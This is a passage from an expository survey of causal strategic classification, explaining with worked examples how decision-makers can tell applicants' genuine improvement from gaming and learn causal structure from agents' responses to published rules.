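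Recent methods that seem to avoid causal questions also make assumptions of this kind. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* does not divide features into causal and non-causal ones, on the grounds that decision-makers often lack the knowledge to do so. But it predicts new outcomes from the relationship in past records, so it would predict a gain of ½ in skill under both models in the opening example. That prediction is wrong if skill leads to contributions.

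The paper's experiments can't detect this error. On US census data about income, 2,640 agents in the test set responded to its classifier, and 2,310 of them went from a bad outcome to a good one. But the researchers had no data on what happened to agents after they responded. They generated the new outcomes from the relationship they had fitted to the old records, so changing a feature improved an agent's outcome by construction.

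Avasarala and colleagues state their assumptions more openly. Their retraining algorithms require as inputs the effect of each action on every feature and on the outcome. This is more causal knowledge than Miller and colleagues' theorem would provide, since it includes the strength of each effect as well as its direction.

Miller and colleagues' claim is hard to test because "some sort of causal reasoning" is broad enough to include drawing a graph, assuming that old relationships will persist, and trying a classifier to see whether skill rises. If the claim means that the company must find out which way the arrows point, it is too strong, because rewarding both contributions and test scores can raise skill without that knowledge. But the company can't guarantee a result without causal knowledge, because the same records are compatible with graphs in which the same reward raises skill, lowers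 it or leaves it unchanged.

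## Learning causal direction from how agents respond

A company that cannot tell from its records whether contributions build skill can publish a classifier and see what happens. Each classifier gives applicants a reason to change particular features, so publishing one is a kind of intervention, and publishing several in turn is a series of experiments. Miller and colleagues' theorem concerns what a decision-maker can work out before any agent responds. Shavit and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can avoid this limit by testing rules on real agents.

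In the two-variable case, contributions X and skill Y are again standard normal with a correlation of ½, and raising X by an amount a costs ½a². The company scores one group of applicants on f = x and gives a second, randomly chosen group a constant score. Everyone in the first group raises X by 1. If contributions build skill, that group's average skill is ½ higher than the other's, and if skill leads to contributions, the averages are equal. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference has a standard error of 0.14, so the company would be unlikely to miss a gain of ½.

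The company could also compare applicants who have the same X. In the unrewarded group, those with X = 1 have an average skill of ½. If contributions build skill, the average is also ½ in the rewarded group, because X still produces Y in the same way. If skill leads to contributions, the rewarded applicants with X = 1 all started at X = 0, so their average skill is 0. With more than two variables, this comparison can reveal the causal direction in cases where comparing the groups' overall averages cannot.

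### Finding rewards that work

Shavit and colleagues study a linear setting. Agents choose how much effort to put into each action, and each unit of effort changes one or more features at fixed rates. The outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise. The decision-maker initially knows neither the rates nor the weights, and may not see every feature. Agents maximise their score minus half the sum of their squared efforts, and new agents arrive each round. The decision-maker might want to raise outcomes, predict them accurately or learn the true weights, and these aims can require different rules.

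To raise outcomes, the decision-maker first publishes a rule that gives everyone zero and records the average outcome. Then it rewards each of the d visible features alone and records how much the average rises. The final rule weights each feature by its rise, with the weights scaled so that their squares sum to 1. This takes d + 1 rounds, and the d single-feature rules can run at the same time on separate groups. The method works because responses in this model are proportional to the rewards, so their effects add up.

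Suppose the features are training and portfolio scores, and applicants know that training improves their portfolios. They increase their training by 1 if only training is rewarded, and increase both training and polishing by 1 if only portfolios are rewarded. Skill rises by 1 in both cases, so the final rule is 0.71X + 0.71Z, which makes applicants increase their training by 1.41. If applicants ignored the effect of training on portfolios, skill would rise by 1 when training is rewarded and by 0 when portfolios are rewarded, and the same procedure would produce a rule that rewards only training. The company doesn't need to know the causal graph or what applicants believe about it, but it doesn't learn that portfolios are an effect of skill.

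Accuracy is harder to optimise, because every new rule changes the data the company is trying to predict. Shavit and colleagues split the error into two parts: the error on people before they respond, and the squared error in predicting how much their responses change the outcome. Suppose skill leads to contributions and the company scores applicants on ωx, with no constant term. The first part is ω² − ω + 1, which is smallest at ω = ½. Applicants raise X by ω, so their predicted skill rises by ω² while their actual skill stays the same, which adds ω⁴ to the error. The total is smallest at about ω = 0.39.

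The second part can have several local minima, so a search could settle in the wrong one. Shavit and colleagues avoid this if the best rule for people who don't respond overestimates the effect of responses. It does here, since ω = ½ predicts a gain of ¼ that never happens. Their search uses the full error where a rule overestimates the effect and only the first part where it underestimates it. The combined function has only one local minimum, at the best rule. They note that an initial underestimate is harder to correct, because the decision-maker would have to increase each weight by an unknown amount.

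The decision-maker can learn the true weights only if it sees every feature that affects the outcome. It first records features before publishing a rule, then rewards one feature at a time to see how the features change. Next, it computes the rule whose responses would be most informative and fits a regression to the data that this rule produces. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of features. When all the features are visible, the rule that uses the true weights is also the most accurate and raises outcomes most.

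### The published rule as an instrument

A factor the company has not recorded often affects both features and outcomes. In the earlier example with family money L, X := L + U_X and Y := X + L + U_Y, so skill rises by 1.5 with each unit of training across applicants, although training itself adds only 1. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) recovers the true effect by using the published rule as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes the cause and has no other connection to the outcome.

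A rule qualifies if it meets three conditions. It has to influence the features, it must affect the outcome only through them, and it must be independent of the agents' hidden backgrounds. Suppose the company scores applicants on θx and flips a coin for each applicant to set θ to 0 or 1. Raising X by a again costs ½a², so applicants train by θ. The method, called two-stage least squares, then amounts to this:

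1. Find how much average training rises when θ rises by 1. The answer is 1.
2. Find how much average skill rises when θ rises by 1. The answer is also 1.
3. Divide the rise in skill by the rise in training, which gives an effect of 1 per unit.

Applicants who face different rules have the same family money on average, so L cancels out. An ordinary regression on the same records would give 1.44, because most of the differences in training still come from L and U_X. With several features, the division becomes a set of linear equations.

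The coin flip matters because it keeps θ independent of L. Suppose instead that the company set θ = 1 for a year's intake whose average L was 1, and θ = 0 for an intake whose average was 0. Average training would differ by 2 and average skill by 3, and dividing the skill difference by the training difference would give 1.5 again. The rule must also affect the outcome only through the recorded features. Harris and colleagues note that this condition fails in Shavit and colleagues' model, where agents may also change causes that the decision-maker cannot see.

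Their experiment simulated students from a public dataset of 1,000 students' SAT scores, high-school grades and college grades. They made some of the simulated students disadvantaged and set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. After 5,000 simulated applicants, ordinary regression still estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 grade points, while the instrumental estimate had converged to zero. The simulation was built to meet all the method's conditions, so it shows how large the error of ordinary regression can be, but not whether real admissions rules meet those conditions.

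A company that learns the skill only of people it hires can also be misled about the effect of training. Suppose it hires everyone whose training after responding is at least 1, under both values of θ. When θ = 1, everyone gets one more unit of training, so the company hires people who started at 0 or above instead of 1 or above. The average training of those hired rises from 1.83 to 2.13, but their average skill falls from 2.75 to 2.69. Dividing the change in skill by the change in training gives −0.19, so the company would conclude that training makes people worse engineers.

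*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) studies this selection bias and gives conditions under which a single decision-maker can still recover the true effects. With several decision-makers, an applicant responds to all their rules at once and can accept only one offer, so each decision-maker's estimates depend on the rules the others publish. The paper proposes a protocol that all the decision-makers must follow together, and suggests that this would require a regulator.

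### Retraining on the agents' responses

Many decision-makers never run a planned experiment but do refit their classifiers regularly. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) ask whether refitting is enough to separate features that affect the outcome from those that don't. Suppose a student's high-school grades and the make of car their parents drive to a visit day both predict success at university. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, cars will stop predicting success, and the next refit will give them less weight.

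In Bechavod and colleagues' model, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise unrelated to them. Each agent has a budget for changing its features and uses all of it on the one feature that raises its score most per unit of budget. The decision-maker refits a regression to all its data after every n agents. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the regression's estimates become accurate for the features that agents have changed, but the proof does not cover the other features.

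The process can therefore get stuck. In their example, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and changing either takes the same effort. If the first rule puts more weight on feature 1, everyone raises feature 1 to 1 and gets an outcome of 1. Any weight on feature 2 fits these records equally well, since feature 2 is always zero. If the software returns the smallest weights that fit, as is common, the new rule is (1, 0), so agents raise feature 1 again and whoever runs the rule never finds out that feature 2 is worth twice as much.

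Bechavod and colleagues fix this by choosing, among the rules that fit equally well, one with large weights on combinations of features that the data have not covered. In the example, this could be (1, 10). Agents then switch to feature 2, the rule predicts 10 for them but the outcome is 2, and the next regression finds the correct weights. In general, agents will have tried all d features after at most d refits. Until then, the rule can be very wrong, because large weights such as the 10 are guesses meant to make agents try new features.

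### Rewarding one feature at a time

In Bechavod and colleagues' model, features do not affect one another. Yan and colleagues allow any causal graph without cycles, and their decision-maker starts with only the graph's skeleton, which shows which variables are linked but not the direction of each link. They assume causal sufficiency, and they assume that agents know the graph and make soft interventions within a budget.

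The simplest of their methods rewards each feature alone. Take the chain of training, skill and portfolio, with the budget a_X² + a_Z² ≤ 1. When the company rewards portfolios, applicants split their budget between training and polishing, and average skill rises by 0.71. Checking whether skill moves would therefore suggest, wrongly, that portfolios cause skill. So the method compares people with the same value of the rewarded feature, as in the second test at the start of this section:

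1. Reward training. Applicants with X = 2 have an average skill of 2, as they did before. Nothing that the reward changed has disturbed the link, so training must come first, and the company draws X → Y.
2. Reward portfolios. Applicants with Z = 3 used to have an average skill of 2, and now have 1.76. The link has changed, so Z cannot be a cause of Y, and the company draws Y → Z.

With more features, the method repeatedly looks for a feature that has no causes among the unsorted features, draws its arrows and removes it. When testing a feature, it also holds fixed the ancestors it has already found. If no feature passes the test, the outcome must come next.

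Yan and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole graph from n features with n deployments, plus data from before anyone responded. The company needn't know the agents' costs, but the first small change to any feature must cost next to nothing, as it does with squared costs. Otherwise, agents might not change the feature that the company is testing. The proof also assumes away coincidences. For example, if applicants in the second step trained exactly twice as much as they polished, average skill at each portfolio score would stay the same, and the test would not detect the change. Finally, the proof assumes enough agents in each round to measure these distributions exactly.

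When costs are proportional to effort, an applicant whose portfolio is rewarded might only train, and the company would never see anyone change a portfolio directly. Yan and colleagues' method for this case assumes additive noise and rewards the part of a feature that its neighbours in the skeleton do not predict. For portfolios, that part is z − y. Training raises z and y equally, so it does not change the reward, and applicants can gain only by polishing their portfolios. No other feature changes, so the company concludes that the portfolio has no effects in the graph and draws Y → Z. For training, the company rewards x − y/2, since y/2 is the best guess of training from skill. Applicants gain by training, their skill changes, and the company concludes that training has an effect.

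This method works backwards from the end of the graph and needs at most n(n − 1)/2 deployments, where n must include the outcome. The chain therefore takes at most three deployments. The rule z − y rewards pure polishing, but because it depends on skill, the company could award these scores only after observing how skilled the applicants are.

### The best trade-offs without the graph

Yan and colleagues also show that a company can sometimes find every rule worth considering without learning the graph. If the equations are linear and costs are proportional to effort, an agent's best response is to spend the whole budget on one feature, either raising or lowering it. With n features, there are at most 2n possible responses, and each one changes the average outcome by a fixed amount, so the company only needs to see each response once.

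Suppose an applicant's budget buys one unit of training or four units of polishing. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Publish f = x and f = −x. Applicants train one unit more under the first rule and one unit less under the second. Skill rises and falls by 1, and the midpoint of the two groups shows where applicants started.
2. Find a rule that training cannot affect. Training moves X and Z equally, so x − z will do. Publish it and its opposite. Applicants lower or raise their portfolios by 4, and skill stays at its starting level.
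3. For each response, find the most accurate linear rule that would still lead applicants to choose it.
4. Discard any rule that another one beats on accuracy without losing improvement, or the reverse.

Two rules survive. The best predictor, ½X + ½Z, has a squared error of 0.5 but leads everyone to polish, so skill does not improve. A rule close to 0.83X + 0.28Z has an error of 0.61, and it leads everyone to train and raises skill by 1. (Both errors assume that the company adjusts the constant term.)

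Suppose the records also include each applicant's home region and first language, which are linked and cannot be changed. The company will never see an intervention on either, so it cannot learn from its experiments which way the arrow between them points. But no classifier could make anyone change them, so the direction doesn't affect which rules are best, and the four deployments are still enough to see every possible response.

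This is a counterexample to Podimata's claim that rewarding improvement is equivalent to identifying the causal model. It does not contradict Miller and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a solver that has to succeed for any outcome and any costs. The company does not need to know the direction of the causal arrows, but it does rely on causal assumptions, because the method fails if the equations or the costs are not linear.

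### Comparing agents under the same rule

A decision-maker with only one rule in force might still learn something by comparing agents. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) considers American health insurers, which report their customers' diagnoses to the government and receive higher payments for sicker customers. Some report extra diagnoses, an illegal practice called upcoding, which costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. Reporting a disease doesn't cause it, so the direction of causation is already known, and the question is which insurers game most.

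In one model, an insurer whose customers truly have a condition at rate d* reports the rate d that maximises R(d) − λc(d − d*). Here R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. The government sees d but not d*, so it can only put a lower bound on λ. Ranking insurers by that bound can be misleading. Suppose R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration. An insurer with λ = 10 and a true rate of 5 per cent reports 10 per cent, while one with λ = 30 and a true rate of 12 per cent reports about 13.7 per cent. Their bounds are 5 and 3.66 respectively, so the second insurer looks more willing to game, even though it is less willing, because its customers are sicker.

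Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each insurer would have reported for the same customers. With a true rate of 5 per cent, the honest insurer would have reported 6.7 per cent and the other 10 per cent. They prove that ranking insurers by these estimates gives the same order as ranking them by λ, although λ itself remains unknown. The proof assumes that all insurers have the same payment and cost functions, that the records include everything that affects both which insurer a person has and which diagnoses she receives, and that any kind of customer could be with any insurer. It also assumes that every remaining difference is gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding undiagnosed diabetes would wrongly appear to be gaming.

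The tests used simulated data with 20 agents and 500 observations each. When the agents' populations differed a lot, auditing the seven agents that the best causal method ranked highest caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average, against 52 per cent for a method that detects unusual records. Ranking agents by payments alone did worse than a random order when the populations differed most. When the populations were alike, the causal method had no advantage.

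The test on real data is much weaker. It used data on 37,893 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, treated each state as an agent, and ranked states by their rates of diabetes diagnosis after adjusting for earlier diagnoses and demographics. Of 104 statistics about the states, the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy had the strongest positive correlation with the ranking, at 0.29 with a p-value of 0.036. Four of the top five statistics concerned for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that for-profit providers game more. But about four of the 104 statistics would be expected to have p-values that low even if none had any real connection to the ranking.

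*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) separates false reports from real changes by using data from a time when agents had no reason to lie. It assumes that falsely reporting a feature doesn't change the variables that the feature affects. Suppose applicants report one more unit of training than in earlier years, but their portfolio scores are only 0.4 higher. If nobody polished their portfolio and each unit of training adds 1 to the score, 0.4 of the extra training is real and 0.6 is made up. To do this calculation, the company must already know that training affects portfolios.

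### Changes that agents do not make

All of the experimental methods rely on changes that agents make. If a feature is too hard to change, or the reward is too small to notice, rewarding the feature reveals nothing about its effects. The company can detect this by checking whether the feature changed, but lies are harder to detect. If applicants invent contributions, X appears to rise while skill stays the same, and the company concludes that contributions do not build skill even if they do. Bechavod and colleagues exclude such lies from their model for this reason.

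The methods also depend on what agents believe. Yan and colleagues assume that agents know the graph, but their one-feature-at-a-time method also works with agents who ignore knock-on effects. Such agents change only the rewarded feature, which makes the comparison cleaner. The method's proof assumes that agents change only the rewarded feature and its ancestors, but agents who are wrong about the graph may change other features.

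Suppose training leads to certificates, W := X + U_W, as well as to skill, but applicants wrongly believe that certificates add to training. When the company rewards training, they train and also collect certificates. Applicants with a given amount of training now have more certificates, so training fails the test for coming first. Certificates and portfolios also fail, so the method puts skill first by elimination and draws an arrow from skill to training, the reverse of the truth. The company could notice the mistake because average skill rose when it rewarded training, but the method doesn't use that fact. Yan and colleagues leave open the case where neither side knows the graph, and note that agents' beliefs would also change during the experiments.

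### What the experiments cost agents

In the two-variable test, each rewarded applicant spends effort worth ½ to her. Everyone's score rises by 1, so the ranking stays the same, and if the company interviews a fixed number of people from the group, nobody's chances improve. If skill leads to contributions, 100 applicants have together spent effort worth 50, and the only result is that the company has learned something useful.

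Other experiments do more harm. In the linear method, the rule f = −x rewards people for training less and lowers their skill by 1, and they stay less skilled after the company drops the rule. Rules that reward features with no effect on the outcome also favour applicants who are good at changing those features. Harris and colleagues prove that a rule with the true causal weights treats applicants alike if they match on the features that affect the outcome and on their ability to improve them. They also prove that under other rules the gap between such applicants can be arbitrarily large.

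These papers mostly consider the burden on the decision-maker. Yan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues evaluate their methods by the number of rounds they take. Shavit and colleagues warn that accuracy falls while the decision-maker explores, and recommend their methods for outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than those that take a whole career. Bechavod and colleagues prefer retraining to testing features one by one because a bank may not want to ignore most of a customer's data to learn. In simulations on random chains, Yan and colleagues found that their one-feature-at-a-time method caused smaller total losses than a general-purpose search that ignored causal structure. These losses included prediction errors and falls in the average outcome, but not agents' effort.

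A gentler approach is to vary an existing rule slightly. Shavit and colleagues note that their procedure for raising outcomes still works if the decision-maker adds the same weights to every test rule. Harris and colleagues suggest varying a reasonable rule at random, by amounts small enough to be acceptable. When costs are proportional to effort, this approach can fail because a small change in the rule may not change anyone's choice of feature.

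Smaller variations also require more people. In the family money example, suppose the company sets θ to 1 + s or 1 − s at random. Halving s doubles the typical error of the estimate, so the company needs four times as many applicants for the same precision. The variation makes each applicant put in extra effort worth ½s² on average, and halving s cuts this to a quarter. The total extra effort is therefore the same for any s, and a smaller s only spreads it over more people.

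## Unmeasured causes and actions that are not features

An applicant can improve in a way that the company has no measurement for. Suppose the company replaces portfolios with a written test. Knowledge K, which nobody measures, raises both the test score S and later job performance Y:

K := U_K

S := K + U_S

Y := K + U_Y

The noise terms are independent standard normals. An hour of study raises K by 1. An hour of test drill, such as practising the question format, raises S by 1 but does not change K. The company sees the score rise by 1 in both cases, but only study raises performance.

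The company's graph contains only the score S and performance Y. The score is not an ancestor of performance, so it is a spurious feature, and under the positional definition any applicant who raises it is gaming, whether by studying or by drilling. If the graph also includes K and the two actions, study points to K, which points to both S and Y, while drill points only to S. Study is then an ancestor of performance and drill is not, so the same definition gives them different labels.

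Miller and colleagues' measure I(f) has the same problem. If the company scores applicants on f = s and everyone responds by studying for an hour, average performance rises by 1. But the formula uses the performance applicants would have had if their scores had been one point higher. In the company's graph, that performance is the same as before, so I(f) = 0. The company would find the gain if it compared performance before and after.

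The formula misses it because the company's graph omits knowledge, K, which then becomes part of the noise. The model is S := N_S and Y := N_Y, where N_S = K + U_S and N_Y = K + U_Y have a correlation of ½. A counterfactual keeps an agent's noise terms fixed, but studying changes both of them, so no intervention on S, hard or soft, can represent an hour of study.

The company could not tell from scores alone whether applicants had studied or drilled. Before anyone responds, people with a score of s have an average performance of s/2. If everyone studies for an hour, that average becomes (s + 1)/2, and if everyone drills, it becomes (s − 1)/2. If half study and half drill, it stays at s/2. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that the original relationship between features and outcomes still holds, which here would mean that everyone's performance rises by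 ½. In the mixed population, the company's new records would seem to support this assumption, although every applicant gained either 1 or 0. The only sign of the error would be a higher variance in performance among people with the same score, 1.75 instead of 1.5.

### Activities that turn into scores

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, model activities but not the outcome. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. Each activity contributes to one or more features at known rates, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and publishes a rule that turns features into a score. The evaluator also decides which activities it wants the agent to do.

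In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. In one version, an hour of each activity contributes the following amounts.

| Activity | Test | Homework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

The teacher can get the student to only study, even though studying is never the fastest way to raise either mark. Suppose marks rise in proportion to the hours spent on each activity, and the weights on test and homework add up to 1. An hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, so it adds 2 to the grade whatever the weights. An hour of cheating adds 3 times the weight on the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 times the weight on homework. Studying raises the grade at least as fast as cheating or copying if neither weight is above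 ⅔. If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating raises it fastest, so the student cheats.

Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 to each mark. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. No weights can prevent this. At least one weight is ½ or more, so an hour of cheating or an hour of copying adds at least 1.5 to the grade, while an hour of studying adds 1.

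Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this comparison into a general condition. The *substitutability* κ of an activity is the least total effort, spent on any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on that activity does. It is never more than 1, because an activity can replace itself. They prove that the evaluator can get an agent to put all her effort into the activity exactly when κ = 1. In the table, replacing an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour, so κ = 1. In the version where studying contributes 1 to each mark, κ = ⅔.

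The theorem covers every rule under which raising a feature never lowers the score. If any such rule works, a weighted sum of the features works too. A similar condition applies when several activities are wanted at once, where κ is the least effort that can replace one unit of effort divided among them in some proportion. Whether κ equals 1 depends only on the rates. The agent's budget and the diminishing returns affect which weights the evaluator should choose, but not whether suitable weights exist.

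In the example of study and drill, both activities add 1 to the score per hour, so κ = 1 for study. Kleinberg and Raghavan count a rule as incentivising an activity if the activity is one of the agent's best responses. Drill is also a best response here, so applicants may do either. If drill added 1.25 per hour, κ would fall to 0.8, and no way of scoring the test would get anyone to study.

A second measurement can fix this. Suppose the company also asks for a work sample. An hour of study improves it by 1, and test drill doesn't affect it. Even if applicants can rehearse work samples at a rate of 1.25 per hour, replacing an hour of study now takes 0.8 hours of drill plus 0.8 hours of rehearsal, so κ is 1 again. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point about restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both ratings and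 visits.

The theorem shows how an evaluator can get the activities it wants, but it doesn't determine which activities are improvement. A company that sells test drills could use it to get students to drill. The evaluator also has to know the rates, such as how much an hour of cheating adds to a test score, and that is already a lot of causal knowledge.

Yan and colleagues translate this model into a causal graph by making the outcome a noiseless function of the agent's efforts and giving direct changes to features an infinite cost. They conclude that nobody can game in this setting. But the efforts include cheating, which raises the test score. If the outcome depends only on studying, cheating is not an ancestor of the outcome, so it is gaming under the positional definition.

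### Actions that also change hidden features

In Shavit and colleagues' linear model, actions can also change features that affect the outcome but that the decision-maker never sees. Their example is a car insurer that wants to predict how much a customer's accidents will cost. It can see whether she owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Let Y be her safety, meaning how far her expected accident costs are below some fixed level.

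| | Owns a car | Drives a minivan | Motorcycle licence | Defensive driving (hidden) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of one unit on safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from buying a new car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Change from learning to ride a motorcycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

People drive a new car more carefully to protect their investment. Learning to ride a motorcycle makes a driver a little safer because it teaches her how motorcyclists behave, but it also gives her a taste for thrills.

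If the insurer considers only the features it can see, buying a car is gaming because it changes a feature that has no effect on safety. Getting a licence is improvement because it changes a cause of safety and raises safety by 1. Including the hidden variable reverses both classifications, because buying a car raises safety by 2 and learning to ride changes it by 1 − 2 = −1.

The three visible features have the same causal status in both graphs. Having a licence is a cause of safety, and owning a car is not. The verdicts change because the larger graph includes the actions' other effects. A graph can therefore be right about every feature it contains and still lead to the wrong verdict on actions that change those features.

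Suppose actions have the usual cost of half the sum of their squares, and the squared weights of the rule must sum to 1. To raise safety the most, the insurer should put a weight of 0.89 on owning a car and −0.45 on having a licence. This rule looks perverse if one sees only the visible features, because it rewards something that doesn't affect safety and penalises something that improves it. Safety rises by 2.24, partly because the model allows negative actions, so drivers respond by giving up motorcycling. A rule that rewarded only car ownership would raise safety by 2.

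Efthymiou and colleagues have agents exert effort directly on features and remark that this loses no generality. This is true if the graph can include a node for every activity. For example, buying a car can be modeled as effort on a "car purchase" variable with arrows to ownership and defensive driving. Their heart disease graph similarly includes nodes for diet and exercise. But generality is lost if the graph is limited to what the decision-maker measures.

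Including effort in the graph doesn't help if all its effects on the outcome pass through measured features. Harris and colleagues model studying and test preparation courses as hidden efforts that change a student's SAT score and grades. In their equations, college performance depends on those measured features and on a background the student cannot change. If studying and a preparation course raise the same features equally, they must have the same effect on college performance. Studying can improve college performance more only by also raising something else the university measures, such as high-school grades. The model needs a path from study to the outcome that bypasses the score, like the one through K, to separate study from drill when they change the score equally.

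### Shared causes that agents can change

Knowledge is a hidden common cause of test scores and job performance. Models with hidden common causes, such as those of Horowitz and Rosenfeld and of Góis and colleagues, usually keep these causes fixed when agents respond to the classifier. Yan and colleagues' version of the older gaming models assigns an infinite cost to changing them.

For example, suppose the company scores applicants on f = s, and an applicant's disutility from studying for a hours and drilling for b hours is ½(ca² + b²). She then studies for 1/c hours and drills for one hour.

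| Cost factor c of study | Study | Drill | Rise in score | Rise in performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When c = 1, half of the rise in the score reflects real improvement, and when c = 4, a fifth does. Treating everyone who raises a spurious feature as gaming is exactly right only in the last row, but it is a fair approximation when the shared cause is much harder to change than the feature.

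Agents can have an incentive to change a hidden cause that the classifier doesn't use, if that cause affects a feature the classifier does use. The company's classifier doesn't use knowledge, K, but it still rewards studying, because knowledge affects the test score. Horowitz and Rosenfeld reason that agents have no incentive to change the hidden cause because the classifier doesn't use it. That follows if agents can change the correlated feature only directly, but their structure allows that feature to be an effect of the hidden cause.

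Whether agents can change a shared cause depends on the cause and on how much time they have. Harris and colleagues compare their model, in which hidden background is fixed, with Shavit and colleagues' model, in which agents can change hidden features. They consider both reasonable. Students cannot easily change their socioeconomic background, but drivers can change how safely they drive. An applicant who hears about the test a week before she takes it can drill but can't learn much, so treating K as fixed is a good approximation for her, though not for an applicant with a year's notice.

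When applicants can change a hidden cause, the ranking of classifiers can also reverse. In the running example, scoring applicants on training X raised skill Y by 1, and scoring them on portfolios raised it by 0.71. Suppose applicants can also gain skill through private learning K, which the company doesn't record, so that Y := X + K + U_Y. The squares of their training, private learning and polishing must again total at most 1.

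If the company scores applicants on training, they put the whole budget into training and skill rises by 1, as before. If it scores them on portfolios, a unit of any of the three activities adds 1 to the score, so they do 0.58 of each. Two of the activities raise skill, so skill rises by 1.15. The portfolio is now the better incentive, although applicants put a third of their squared budget into polishing. If polishing were impossible, skill would rise by 1.41. Yan and colleagues note that rewarding a proxy that is hard to manipulate can lead agents to act on causes the decision-maker can't see, and can achieve more than rewarding the visible causes.

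### Acting on the outcome itself

Yan and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that agents cannot act on Y directly. In *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) instead assume that agents change Y directly and that their features change as a result.

Their main example is a model of hiring that the economists Coate and Loury published in 1993. Workers are either skilled or unskilled. The employer sees a test score between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for skilled workers, and hires everyone with a score above θ at a wage w. Becoming skilled costs some workers more than others. A worker whose cost is c becomes skilled if

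w × [P(score above θ if skilled) − P(score above θ if unskilled)] > c.

She cannot change her score in any other way.

Suppose an employer hires workers who score above θ. Skilled workers do so with probability 1 − θ² and unskilled workers with probability (1 − θ)², so becoming skilled raises a worker's chance of being hired by 2θ(1 − θ). If the wage is 1 and workers' costs of becoming skilled are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is also the share of workers who become skilled. It is 50 per cent when θ = 0.5 and 18 per cent when θ is 0.1 or 0.9. If the employer hires everyone or nobody, no one has a reason to become skilled.

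The positional definition does not cover what these workers do. They act on Y, which is not its own ancestor under the convention used here, and the score is an effect of Y. The formula for I(f) gives zero for every θ because it represents a response as a change to the score, and changing the score doesn't change skill. Yet θ = 0.5 raises the skilled share from 0 to 50 per cent. The definition should treat actions on Y like actions on Y's ancestors. This is consistent with the proof that only ancestors matter, which applies to agents who act on neither Y nor its ancestors. Every response in the model then counts as improvement, and nobody can game, because the score changes only when skill does.

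Improvement can still leave workers worse off. Suppose the employer gains 1 from each skilled worker it hires and loses nothing by hiring an unskilled one. An employer that takes the current share of skilled workers as given will hire everyone, and then nobody becomes skilled. An employer that anticipates how workers will respond does best with θ at about 0.39, which makes 48 per cent of them skilled. The average wage net of training costs is then 0.48, compared with 1 when the employer hires everyone.

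Somerstep and colleagues found the same conflict in simulations where skill varies continuously and every hired worker earns the same wage. An anticipating employer had more qualified workers, but workers were better off overall under an employer that only reacted.

People can raise their skill only by doing something, such as taking a course or reading a textbook, and each of these activities is a cause of skill. "Acting on Y" is therefore shorthand for acting on causes that the graph leaves out. In the running example, if we deleted K and let applicants add to Y directly at the same cost, the improvements would still be 1 and 1.15. So assuming that agents can't act on Y amounts to assuming that the graph contains every changeable cause of Y. The assumption holds for Yan and colleagues' borrower, who becomes more likely to repay by finding a better-paid job, if the bank records income. It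 fails for a borrower who becomes more likely to repay by learning to budget, unless the bank has a feature for budgeting.

Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, generalise the hiring model by adding a variable A for the agent's action, which affects both the features and the outcome Y. If A equals Y, this is Somerstep and colleagues' model. The classifier changes how many people choose each action, but not the distribution of features and outcomes among those who choose a given action.

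The test example fits this framework, with three possible actions: doing nothing, studying for an hour and drilling for an hour. Suppose a new scoring rule leads 30 per cent of applicants to study and 20 per cent to drill. The average score rises by 0.5 and average performance by 0.3. A company that knows what each action does can work out these percentages from the rises in the two averages. The 0.3 rise in performance means that 30 per cent studied, and the other 0.2 of the rise in scores must come from drilling. The company still can't tell which applicants studied and which drilled.

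Bracale and colleagues assume that each agent chooses the action with the highest benefit minus cost, where the cost varies from person to person. The company can learn how those costs are distributed by publishing different rules and recording the share of agents who choose each action. It needs a finite list of actions, and it must know the features and outcomes that go with each one or have enough data to estimate them.

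The assumption that each action has a fixed distribution fits workers who decide whether to become skilled before they know how they will score. It fits less well if applicants already know their scores and the company sets a pass mark, because then only those just short of the mark study. If the company raises the mark from 0 to 2, different people study, and they start with more knowledge on average. The distribution of scores and performance among people who study therefore depends on the classifier, even though an hour of study still raises each of them by 1.
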